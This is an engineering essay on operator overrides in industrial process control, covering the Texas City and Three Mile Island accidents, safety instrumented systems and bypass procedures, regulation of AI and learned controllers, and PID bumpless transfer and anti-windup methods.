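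At 12:42 p.m., the operator began to open the valve because he was worried that no product was leaving. By 1:02 p.m. he had it 70% open, and the outflow matched the feed. This was the right command, but it came too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, and the rapid heating kept pushing the level up. Liquid spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m., and the vapour cloud ignited six minutes later.

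Automatic mode would probably have done better, even with the bad transmitter. The CSB notes that the level loop used the same reading as the operator's screen. That reading stayed between 78% and 97% all morning, above the 50% setpoint, so a controller in automatic would have kept opening the valve to lower the level. This is an inference from the recorded values, and it depends on the direction of the error. If the false reading had fallen below 50%, the controller would have closed the valve while the tower was already overfull.

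The operator was following a common practice. In the 19 start-ups over five years that the CSB examined, crews often ran this valve in manual. The level tended to swing violently, and operators said that manual mode and a high level gave them better control. In 15 of the 19 start-ups, the liquid rose beyond the transmitter's range. Managers had access to the computer records, but engineers and supervisors said they did not know about these departures from the procedure.

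BP maintained after the Texas City accident that following the procedures would have prevented it. The CSB replied that management had let the procedures go out of date and had tolerated departures from them. Two of its investigators, Mackenzie and Holmstrom (2008), argue more generally in *Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery* that human error is a symptom of underlying problems. Texas City had many of them. The day operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, on five or six hours of sleep a night. He was also running two other process units. By BP's own assessment, running all three units at steady state took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting any start-up work. His training had not covered the hazard of overfilling a tower.

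### Experiments on taking over

An accident shows how badly an intervention can go, but not how often people succeed. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people intervene in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The study recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and analysed data from 87. Each participant dealt with three failures. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and the participant had to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set it by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling system failure set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

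Four groups had four levels of help, with each level adding something to the one before. The table gives the probability of success that the researchers estimated with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables depend on one another.

| Help available | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
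| Alarms filtered by priority | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Also on-screen procedures | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Also AI advice | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

The fall from left to right is far larger than most of the differences between groups. People with little experience took over a single failed loop almost perfectly but mostly failed when the alarms multiplied. The ranking of the aids in the last column is much less certain. In a second model, a logistic regression, the four groups came out at 0.31, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.45, and AI advice ranked first instead of third. When Amazu and colleagues compared error rates between neighbouring groups directly, the only significant difference was that filtering alarms reduced errors in the hardest scenario. That was one of several dozen comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. AI advice did help people react and recover faster in the two easier scenarios.

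The speed with which a participant switched from automatic to manual control did not help either model predict success. The number of alarms was the best predictor in the Bayesian network. When the researchers added questionnaire answers to the regression, it showed that participants who rated their own grasp of the situation highly were much less likely to fail. The hard part seems to be working out what to do after taking over.

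This experiment provides little evidence about skill loss, because its participants were novices rather than experienced operators who were out of practice. The 22% success rate is alarming, but it cannot show that the automation should have kept control, because each scenario began with equipment that had already failed and there was no working controller to take the plant back.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on the same simulator, which compared people with and without AI advice. Across 47 participants, the advice reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. The paper also describes a nuclear control-room study in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors with a decision aid. Abbas and colleagues propose automation that intervenes when it predicts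 that the operator is likely to fail. In one version, the program needs the operator's approval before it automates the recovery, so the operator keeps the final decision despite that prediction.

Alarms warned participants in the formaldehyde experiments that something was wrong. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment on failures that come without warning. The automation overtakes other vehicles, but on some runs it fails to detect a motorcyclist and steers across the rider's path, and only the driver can prevent a collision. Texas City was closer to this kind of failure, because the screen showed a plausible level throughout.

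### Loops left in manual

An override that holds until a person releases it can also last far longer than anyone intended. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, Van der Bijl reports expert estimates that more than 65% of control loops underperform and up to 30% run in manual. Van der Bijl works for Yokogawa, which sells control systems, and cites no survey. The 30% is close to the figure that Desborough and Miller of Honeywell gave in 2002. Little may have changed in two decades, or vendors may be repeating an old number. Both companies sell remedies for the problem, and neither figure shows how many of the loops running in manual should be.

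A forgotten override does harm because plant conditions change while the setting stays fixed. If an operator sets the steam valve to 40% for one feed rate and the feed rate rises overnight, nothing adjusts the steam. A timed reminder that lists every loop in manual, with the reason and the name of the person who switched it, leaves the decision with the operator. Cancelling overrides after a fixed time would be a worse solution because the controller might resume while a crew was still working on the valve. The reminder would also have given the day shift in Desborough and Miller's example a better chance of learning what the night shift had changed.

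Leaving a control loop in manual mode does not necessarily keep operators in practice. If the valve stays at 40% for a month, no one is actively controlling the process. The hands-on period that Bainbridge proposes for each shift means steering the process and watching how it responds.

Some loops stay in manual because no automatic controller has been good enough. According to Van der Bijl, PID and more advanced methods could not handle the distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant, so experienced staff ran it by judgement. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then ran it for nearly a year, and Yokogawa credits the system with cutting steam use by 40%. Staff who used to run such a column by hand are well placed to notice when the learned controller goes wrong. Their successors will not have had that practice, which is the concern Bainbridge described in 1983.

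### Which findings count against precedence

A finding counts against operator precedence if the outcome would have been better with a controller that could refuse the operator. Most of the evidence on poor takeovers does not meet this test. In the formaldehyde experiments, the automatic control had failed, so letting it refuse the operator would have kept a broken loop in control. The alarm flood is a reason to filter alarms. The split screens and dirty gauge at Texas City are reasons to show inflow, outflow and an independent level together, and the operator's 29 consecutive shifts are a reason to limit working hours. These changes would all raise p without reducing the operator's authority.

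The closed level valve at Texas City meets the test. A level controller with the power to refuse manual mode would probably have drained the tower in time. But it would have relied on a faulty transmitter whose error happened to leave the reading on the safe side of the setpoint, and a plant cannot count on that. An independent switch that cut off the feed at a high level would have worked whoever controlled the valve. Such protection limits the harm from a wrong override, but only if the plant maintains it. The tower's separate switch could only sound an alarm, and it was broken. To save time, supervisors had stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks the day before.

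Precedence also achieves less in the very fast failures that Bainbridge discusses. An operator who needs several minutes to understand a fault cannot stop one that develops in seconds, even if the operator's commands override the controller's. Such faults call for automatic protection, but they are no reason to let the ordinary controller reject the operator's commands when there is time to think.

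Skill loss gradually weakens the case for giving the operator precedence. A more reliable controller lowers p and also gives operators less practice at the overrides that matter. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the erosion of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI in plants, and recommend keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. That fallback is of little use if nobody can run the plant by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She added that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses.

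By contrast, the Texas City refinery's training department lost half its budget between 1998 and 2004, and its staff fell from 28 to 8. The department had been asking for simulators since 2000, but management balked at the cost. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that the refinery could have bought several simulators for every process unit with the money the accident would cost.

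## Safety functions that outrank the operator, and what the rules require

An operator can override any controller that runs the process, but not the safety equipment that shuts it down. If the safety instrumented system has cut off the steam to a distillation column, switching the column's temperature loop to manual will not restore it. Nuclear plants protect their emergency cooling in a similar way, and machine builders do the same for emergency stops.

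### Why the safety system is separate

According to Wolters Kluwer (2017), a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic solvers and final elements. The logic solver is the computer that determines whether to act, and the final elements are usually shut-off valves. One system may carry out many safety functions, each protecting against a particular hazard.

Process plants follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), and each higher level cuts the allowed failure rate tenfold. A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function between once in 100 and once in 1,000. Under the first edition, IEC (2003), a plant may not count on its ordinary controls to reduce a risk tenfold unless it designs them to the safety standard as well. Otherwise,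 it must keep them separate enough that they cannot compromise the safety system. A second edition replaced this text in 2016 but kept both principles.

An example with invented numbers shows why separation matters. Suppose the column's pressure control fails once in ten years, and an independent shutdown fails 1 in 200 times it is needed. The pressure then passes its limit unchecked about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose the shutdown shares the control loop's pressure transmitter, and a fifth of the control failures happen because that transmitter sticks at a low reading. In those cases the shutdown receives the same false reading and does nothing. The pressure now passes its limit unchecked about once in 49 years, although the logic solver and the shut-off valve are as reliable as before.

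The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) adds that plants change their ordinary controls far more often than their safety systems, and that separating the two lets engineers make those changes without proving each time that the protection still works. This matters more for a learned controller, which engineers may retrain whenever the process changes. Separation also makes the safety system easier to check and harder to attack.

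In older plants the two systems often had no connection. By 2017, according to the 61508 Association, suppliers were increasingly putting them on a common network with separate logic solvers, though few ran both on a single logic solver. Such designs can still meet the standard, but the same team may engineer and maintain both systems, and can repeat its mistakes in each.

The 2003 edition also kept artificial intelligence out of some safety equipment. A plant could choose a logic solver for a SIL 2 function based on its record in earlier use, but only after a formal assessment. One condition was that the system used neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration".

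### How a trip works

Engineers call an automatic safety shutdown a trip. On the column, a typical high-pressure trip would go as follows:

1. Three pressure transmitters, none of them used by the control loops, measure the pressure.
2. The logic solver compares each reading with the trip point and acts if at least two of the three exceed it. One faulty transmitter can therefore neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.
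3. The logic solver cuts the power to a small valve, which releases the compressed air that was holding the steam shut-off valve open. A spring closes the shut-off valve. A power cut or a loss of air would have the same result.
4. The steam stops, whatever position the operator or the temperature controller has chosen for the control valve, because both valves sit in the same pipe.
5. The shut-off valve stays closed after the pressure has fallen, until someone resets the trip.

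IEC requires the last step unless a function's specification provides otherwise. While the steam is off, the column cools and the temperature loop opens its control valve, so a hasty reset would send a surge of steam into the column. The operator can avoid this by first putting the loop in manual and closing the control valve.

The operator cannot keep the column running past a trip but can always shut it down by hand. IEC normally requires a manual means of doing so, such as a push button, that operates the final elements without going through the logic solver. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* counts pressing it as a protective action in its own right, and gives about 10 seconds as an example of a time too short to rely on an operator.

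### How a plant authorises a bypass

Technicians sometimes have to bypass, or switch off, a safety function to test or repair it while the plant runs. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky* quotes the conditions in the second edition of IEC 61511. The process may continue only if a hazard analysis has determined that other measures in place reduce the risk enough. The operator must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before ending it, and how long it may last. Locks or passwords must protect the bypass switch. The first edition already required an alarm or a procedure to alert the operator to any bypass.

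Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the American committee on these standards since 1994, describes the paperwork in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, which sells software for it. Someone files a request for a temporary change, stating what will be out of service and for how long. A risk assessment follows, then a list of compensating measures. Instrument engineers, operations and management may each have to approve the request before the bypass begins, and the request stays open until the function is working again. If no other device can do the function's job, a person usually has to do it. The list must then specify which measurement to watch, the value at which to act, what to do, and whether a human could do it in time.

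Marszal traces the commonly used 72-hour limit on bypasses to the working week, so that a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon can wait for Monday's day shift. One 72-hour bypass a year puts a function out of service 0.8% of the time, which is most of the downtime allowed for a SIL 2 function, whose unavailability from all causes must stay below 1%. Standards Malaysia's *Functional Safety* (2011) tightened the international guidance by requiring a formal procedure, such as the one for managing plant changes, to control every bypass.

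Bypass software from Schneider Electric, Elliott's employer, can prevent an operator from ending a bypass while process conditions would trigger a trip. This avoids an accidental shutdown, but it also keeps the protection off when it is most needed, so safety then depends on the compensating measures.

People therefore have final authority over a safety function, but several of them decide in advance and in writing, rather than one operator deciding under pressure.

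### Actions that run to completion

In American nuclear plants, a protective action must continue to completion once it has been started, automatically or by hand, under IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Only a deliberate action by an operator may then return the system to normal. Without this rule, emergency cooling pumps started by low pressure might stop when the pressure briefly recovered, then have to start again at the next dip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to look for "seal-in" features, which hold the start signal after the reading that triggered it has returned to normal.

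*Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition asked whether the rule still allowed a system to stop itself automatically as part of normal control. The committee revised the wording to clarify the point. The standard also lets an operator stop a safety action deliberately, while protecting the action from interruption by a passing signal or a careless touch.

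Applications filed since May 1999 for new American reactors must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE Standard 603, while older plants may meet it or an earlier standard. In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition, with comments open until 17 February 2026.

The emergency stop is a simpler equivalent for machines. ISO 13850 (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as those that free a trapped person. No start command may take effect until someone resets the stop by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. The standard suits machines that are safe when stationary, unlike some chemical reactors, where the reaction goes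 on producing heat and the cooling has to keep running.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of operators overriding a safety function that had acted correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure and then stuck open, letting the reactor's cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the electrical signal to stay open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

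About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. It was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Within three minutes of the pumps starting, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Nobody closed the backup valve behind the stuck one until 6:22 a.m., more than two hours after the accident began, and about half the core melted.

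The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded later that year that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on through its early stages. Their command met all four conditions of an operator override, so a rule that operators' commands always take priority would have allowed it.

The case against the operators' override is also stronger at Three Mile Island than at Texas City, where the level controller depended on the same faulty transmitter as the operator. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island responded to pressure, and the pressure reading was correct. The operators had that reading too, but gave more weight to the pressuriser level.

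Operators should still be able to turn such pumps down. Injection has to end at some point, and if it starts by mistake it can fill the system and put a cold reactor vessel under high pressure. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a sound test for when to stop. Eighteen months before that accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back injection after a relief valve stuck open. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

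A bulletin issued by the regulator in April 1979, within days of the accident, told plants of this design to keep the injection running for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 50 °F below its boiling point at the existing pressure, unless other emergency pumps had taken over the cooling. The operator could still stop the pumps, but only under conditions that engineers had worked out beforehand. The NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures* describes the longer follow-up, in which the regulator used computer models to check the analyses that reactor makers used to write emergency procedures.

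### The order of authority

Putting these rules together with the operator's precedence over controllers gives four ranks:

| Rank | Source of the command | What can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety function | A bypass or reset, under rules set in advance |
| 2 | Operator | A safety function |
| 3 | Regulatory controller | The operator or a safety function |
| 4 | Supervisory or learned controller | Any of the above |

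A regulatory controller usually accepts the setpoints it receives from the layer above. It outranks that layer because it can keep the process steady without those setpoints, and because an engineer can limit which ones it accepts. A learned controller that drives a valve directly does the same job, but it still belongs in the lowest rank, the rank Fieldbus gives any remote program that writes outputs.

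The ranking determines which command reaches the equipment, but a higher-ranked command isn't necessarily more likely to be right. There is one exception to the operator's lower rank: when an operator presses the manual trip, that command ranks as a safety function, and no controller can reverse it.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to provide an override. Article 14 requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to enable the people overseeing a system to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

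Whether these rules apply to industrial control depends on the term "safety component". As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does the same for safety components of products covered by certain EU laws, including those on machinery and pressure equipment, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A learned controller that saves steam on a chemical company's distillation column would probably fall outside both groups.

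A learned controller for a town's heating network is a harder case. It may only choose efficient setpoints, which is not a safety function, but the Act's definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The network's operator could reply that a separate safety system would catch the failure. That argument seems reasonable, but regulators and courts will have to settle it.

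None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as heating and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply sooner, from 20 January 2027. Under it, a control system that has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A more general clause, also in the directive now in force, requires the selected operating mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. This is similar to the operator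 override on a control loop.

Unlike the first edition of IEC 61511, the Regulation allows machine learning to perform safety functions. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning if their behaviour is "self-evolving", a term it does not define. A controller that keeps learning in service surely qualifies, but a maker could argue that a network whose weights no longer change does not. The Regulation covers assemblies with powered moving parts, so it applies more clearly to pumps, compressors and robots than to a column.

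### American pipeline rules

In the United States, federal rules from 2009 cover manual operation of gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines. In these rules, the "operator" is the pipeline company and the "controller" is the person at the screen. The company must define the controller's authority to make decisions in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and name anyone who may overrule the controller. It must also test a communication plan for running the pipeline safely by hand at least once a year.

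To catch forgotten overrides, the rules also require the company to identify, every month, safety-related points that have had forced or manual values for longer than the work required. These duties are binding now and apply whatever kind of software runs the pipeline. They ensure that people can run the line without an automatic controller, but they do not require any particular controller to accept an override.

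### Official advice on AI in plants

The most direct official advice on learned controllers is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued on 3 December 2025 by nine agencies in seven countries, advises plants to make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to set thresholds for leaving AI control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety. The heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied already had such a threshold, based on the temperature of its buffer tank.

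CISA and its partners are warier of AI that acts on the process than of AI that only advises. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend limiting active control by AI without a person involved. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also want buyers to agree with suppliers on when an AI feature can be switched off, and to keep control over switching it off. They leave the thresholds to each plant, which is sensible given how much processes differ, but a plant could follow the advice and still set a threshold too loose to help.

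ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, treats the same problem more generally. It concerns the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how they work. It covers observing the system's state, transferring control, handling uncertainty during the transfer, and testing that the arrangement works. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

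### An override or only a stop

Stopping a controller is much less than overriding it. An operator who can only switch off a learned controller still needs some way to run the process afterwards, and stopping the process as well may not make it safe. The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down when the operators cut back the cooling. The texts differ on which of the two they require:

| Text | Legal force | Override | Stop |
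|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required where appropriate | Required where appropriate |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Required in effect: the selected mode prevails | Emergency stop, with some exceptions |
| US pipeline rules | Binding now | No, but a tested plan for manual operation | Not specified |
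| IEEE 603 (1991) | Binding on newer US reactors | Not covered | Manual start of protective actions |
| IEC 61511 | Standard, binding where a law or contract adopts it | Not covered | Manual trip |
| ISO 13850 | Standard, binding where a law or contract adopts it | Not covered | Emergency stop |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | Guidance on transferring control | Guidance on intervening |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Advises a return to conventional or manual control | Advises a way to bypass the AI |

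Even Article 14 does not specify how long an override must last, so a system that accepted an operator's command and cancelled it a minute later might comply. None of these texts requires other automated loops to refrain from counteracting an operator's override. Safety functions do have this kind of protection, since IEC requires engineers to confirm before a plant starts up that the ordinary controls and other connected systems do not interfere with the safety system.

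## Handing a single loop back to automatic control

Returning a loop to automatic control is riskier than taking it over. When the operator switches to manual, the valve normally stays where the controller left it until the operator moves it. When the operator switches back to automatic, a formula that has had no effect on the process for minutes or weeks suddenly sets the valve, and its integral term may have drifted far by then.

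### How the valve jumps from 40% to 80%

Take the column's temperature loop again, driving the steam valve directly, with new numbers. The thermometer covers a range of 100 °C, so a column at 85 °C with a setpoint of 90 °C has an error of 5%. The gain K is 2, meaning 2 points of valve travel for each 1% of error, and the integral time Ti is 5 minutes. The integral term stands at 30%, which gives an output of

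u = K·e + I = 2·5 + 30 = 40%

The plant now runs short of steam, so the operator puts the loop in manual and holds the valve at 40% for 20 minutes. The column stays at 85 °C. If nothing protects the integral term, it keeps growing at

dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e = (2/5)·5 = 2% per minute

After 20 minutes in manual, the controller's integral term has risen 40 points to 70%. The controller now calculates an output of 80%, but the valve is still at 40%. When the operator selects automatic, the valve jumps to 80%, perhaps while steam is still short.

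The column also overheats after the jump. Suppose a valve position of 45% would hold it at 90 °C. When the column reaches that temperature, the proportional term is zero but the integral term is still at least 70%, so the temperature keeps rising. At 5 °C above the setpoint, the integral term falls by 2 points a minute, so removing the 25-point surplus takes more than 12 minutes. If the column had been 5 °C too hot during the override instead of too cold, the same drift would have shut the valve completely on the return to automatic control.

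Windup like this can happen whenever a controller's output has no effect on the process. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) simulated a room whose heating shut down for eight hours overnight while the controller kept integrating the error from its 21 °C setpoint. After the restart, the room overshot by more than 6 °C and had not recovered when the simulation ended. With anti-windup protection, the overshoot stayed below half a degree.

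In *The power of external-reset feedback*, Shinskey (2006) recalls the same problem in early batch reactors. Plants filled the reactor cold, with the temperature controller already in automatic and a separate valve blocking the steam. By the time someone opened the block valve, the integral term had reached its maximum, and the steam control valve stayed wide open until the temperature crossed the setpoint. If the reaction produced its own heat, the plant could lose the batch to the overshoot.

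### Correcting the integral term

Freezing the integral term while the loop is in manual does not always prevent a jump in valve position on return, because the frozen term gradually loses its relation to the valve position the process requires. In the example it works, because the term is still 30% on return and the valve stays at 40%. But suppose the feed to the column increases during the override, and the operator opens the valve to 55% to bring the temperature back to 90 °C. The error is then zero and the frozen term is still 30%, so the valve drops from 55% to 30% on return. Shinskey raises the same objection to freezing the integral term of the idle controller in selector control.

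Many controllers freeze the integral term only when the output reaches a limit, as Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes. That rule alone would not have prevented the jump to 80%, because the computed output would have taken 30 minutes to reach 100%.

A better remedy is to recalculate the integral term at the moment of the switch, so that the formula reproduces the operator's output:

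I = u − K·e = 40 − 2·5 = 30%

The valve then stays at 40%. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, a change of mode that causes no jump in the output. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* takes the same formula from the International Society of Automation (ISA) dictionary and adds that real controllers need a more complicated version. The reset is exact and needs no tuning, but it relies on a single reading. If noise makes the error look like 6% at that instant, the integral term is set to 28%, and the valve drops to 38% as soon as the reading returns to normal.

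Tracking corrects the integral term continuously. The controller compares the output actually applied to the process, u, with the output its own formula gives, v = K·e + I, and feeds the difference back:

dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e + (u − v)/Tt

The tracking time constant, Tt, determines how fast the difference shrinks. In automatic, u and v are equal unless the valve is at a limit, so the extra term vanishes. In manual, it pulls the integral term towards a value that fits the operator's output. It does not quite get there while an error remains, because the first term keeps pushing the other way. The two balance when

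v − u = K·e·Tt/Ti

With a Tt of 1 minute, the remaining gap is 2 points, and the valve moves from 40% to 42% when the loop returns to automatic. With a Tt of 5 minutes, equal to the integral time, the gap is 10 points. A designer can remove the gap by switching off the first term, (K/Ti)·e, while the loop is in manual. The integral term then settles at 30%.

MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* shows how much tracking can matter. In its simulation, a manual signal brings a process to its target of 40, and a PID controller takes over after 150 seconds. The process stays at its target with tracking, but without it swings so far that the plot's scale runs from 0 to 600 instead of 0 to 50.

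How to choose Tt is less settled. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, describe Tt = Ti as the common rule of thumb for proportional-integral controllers. In their simulations of valves at their limits, no method was best in every case. The rule worked well for many setpoint changes, but for disturbances the best Tt was always shorter than Ti, and in one case a tuned value reduced the accumulated error by 38%. Because these results are for valves at their limits, they do not establish the best Tt for manual mode, where a short Tt is better according to the formula for the gap.

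*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) reports smooth switching with Tt = Ti in simulations where a selector switches a valve between several controllers. The selector switches when the controllers' outputs cross, so there is no gap between them. An operator can select automatic at any time, including when the controller's output differs from the manual one, so this result is consistent with the 10-point gap in the example.

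Tracking also depends on feeding back the right value. If a limit reduces the operator's command, the controller has to track the reduced value. If the valve sticks or a technician moves it by hand, the controller needs a measurement of the valve's position. The teaching notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* recommend such measurements as best practice for industrial automation.

### The velocity form and external reset

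Some controllers avoid a stored integral term altogether. In the velocity form, also called the incremental form, the controller calculates only the change in output at each step and adds it to the previous output:

u(now) = u(before) + K·[e(now) − e(before)] + K·(Δt/Ti)·e(now)

Here Δt is the time between steps. As Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out, the actuator's position then stores the integral. If u(before) is the value the operator applied, the valve starts from 40% when the loop returns to automatic control, and with one step per second the first step adds only about 0.03 points. Morgan and McMillan (2023) trace the idea to the automatic ship steering that Elmer Sperry built in 1911, before electronic control.

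The velocity form can still cause a bump if the stored error, e(before), is out of date. If the program does not update it in manual and the column cools from 85 °C to 82 °C during the override, the first step on return adds 2·3 = 6 points. The first version of the code in *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* has this flaw because the controller does not run during manual operation. A later version makes no move the first time it runs, which solves the problem at start-up, but it would still use an old measurement if the operator took over the loop later. The velocity form also needs an integral term, since a purely proportional version could settle at any error.

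External reset feedback keeps the integral term but calculates it from the valve's measured position, F:

Ti·dI/dt = F − I

u = K·e + I

When the valve follows its command, F equals u, so F − I equals K·e, which gives the ordinary proportional-integral law. Shinskey traces the method to 1929, when "Doc" Mason of the instrument maker Foxboro replaced a spring inside a pneumatic controller with a bellows connected to the controller's output. Morgan and McMillan suggest that Taylor, another manufacturer, may have been the first to feed the bellows with the valve's actual position, in 1933. They add that the feature was lost in the move to electronic controllers, though one supplier kept it and another has restored it.

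External reset helps most when the valve or pump is slow. Shinskey simulated a level loop whose integral time was half the time the valve needed for a full stroke. The loop handled a 10% disturbance well, but a 17% disturbance caused growing oscillations because the integral term changed faster than the valve could move. Feeding back the valve's measured position stopped the oscillations. Shinskey also describes a nuclear plant where a feedwater pump responded more slowly than expected. Engineers had to raise the flow controller's integral time from 0.18 to 1.6 minutes to make the loop stable. He recommends external reset from the measured pump speed instead.

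The method has two weaknesses. First, if the position signal differs from the command when everything is at rest, the loop settles away from its setpoint. With a K of 2, a signal that reads 2 points low causes a lasting error of 1%. Second, the valve can jump when the loop returns from manual to automatic control. If the operator holds the valve at 40% when the integral term should be 30%, the integral term moves towards 40%, and the valve jumps to about 50% at the switch. *Implementation*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's 2006 textbook *Advanced PID Control*, describes the same limitation in a controller of this kind. The transfer is smooth only if the proportional and derivative part of the output is zero at the switch.

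The table gives the valve position just after the return to automatic control for the two cases above. In the second case, the operator opens the valve to 55% at the start, and the error falls steadily from 5% to zero over the 20 minutes.

| Method | Valve held at 40%, error still 5% | Valve held at 55%, error now zero |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80% | 50% |
| Integral term frozen in manual | 40% | 30% |
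| Integral term reset at the switch | 40% | 55% |
| Tracking, Tt = 1 minute | 42% | 55% |
| Tracking, Tt = 5 minutes | 50% | 55% |
| Velocity form, stored error up to date | 40% | 55% |
| External reset feedback | 50% | 55% |

A test at zero error can miss a bump of 10 points. Engineers commissioning a loop should therefore hold it in manual with a clear error for several integral times, then return it to automatic and record the valve's first movement. They cannot rely on the label alone, because Morgan and McMillan report that no standard yet covers PID fundamentals and terminology, though ISA published a technical report in 2023 as a foundation for one.

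### What a smooth return leaves unsettled

A bumpless transfer sets only the valve's starting position. In the example, resetting the integral term leaves the valve at 40%, but the column is still 5 °C too cold. The integral term therefore starts growing at once and opens the valve at 2% a minute. If the temperature did not respond, the valve would reach 60% in ten minutes. In practice, the extra steam warms the column, so the valve opens more slowly.

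The operator had held the valve at 40% because steam was short, but the formula doesn't account for that. The controller can undo the operator's decision within minutes, without a sudden jump in the valve's position. If the shortage continues, the operator has to either keep the loop in manual or, before returning it to automatic, lower the setpoint or put an upper limit on the valve.

### Two practices called bumpless

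Engineers disagree about whether a bumpless return should also change the setpoint. Brian Hrankowsky, a consultant engineer at a pharmaceutical company, asked McMillan about this after finding both practices in his company's plants. He estimates that 99% of people there use "bumpless" to mean that the setpoint matches the measurement on return, so the controller has no error to correct, and that the other 1% mean that the loop keeps its old setpoint and corrects the error starting from the current output. McMillan answers that every loop needs a smooth transfer whatever its setpoint, and that matching the setpoint to the measurement is a separate option that depends on the process and the operators.

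With setpoint tracking, the column's setpoint falls to 85 °C during the override. When the loop returns to automatic, the error is zero and the integral term is 40%, so the valve stays at 40% until the temperature changes. This option is right when the operator has deliberately brought the process to a new value and wants the controller to hold it there. It also makes external reset bumpless once the integral term has settled, because the proportional term is zero.

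Setpoint tracking also suits start-ups. McMillan recommends it for chemical processes where a program enters the desired setpoint after the loop returns to automatic. In the example, raising the setpoint from 85 °C to 90 °C after the return makes the proportional term open the valve by 10 points at once, so the column reaches its target sooner. This jump is deliberate, but it can disturb other users of the same steam, and McMillan notes that it may worry operators even when it does no harm. He suggests limiting how fast the steam flow can change and using external reset to keep the integral term in step with the actual flow.

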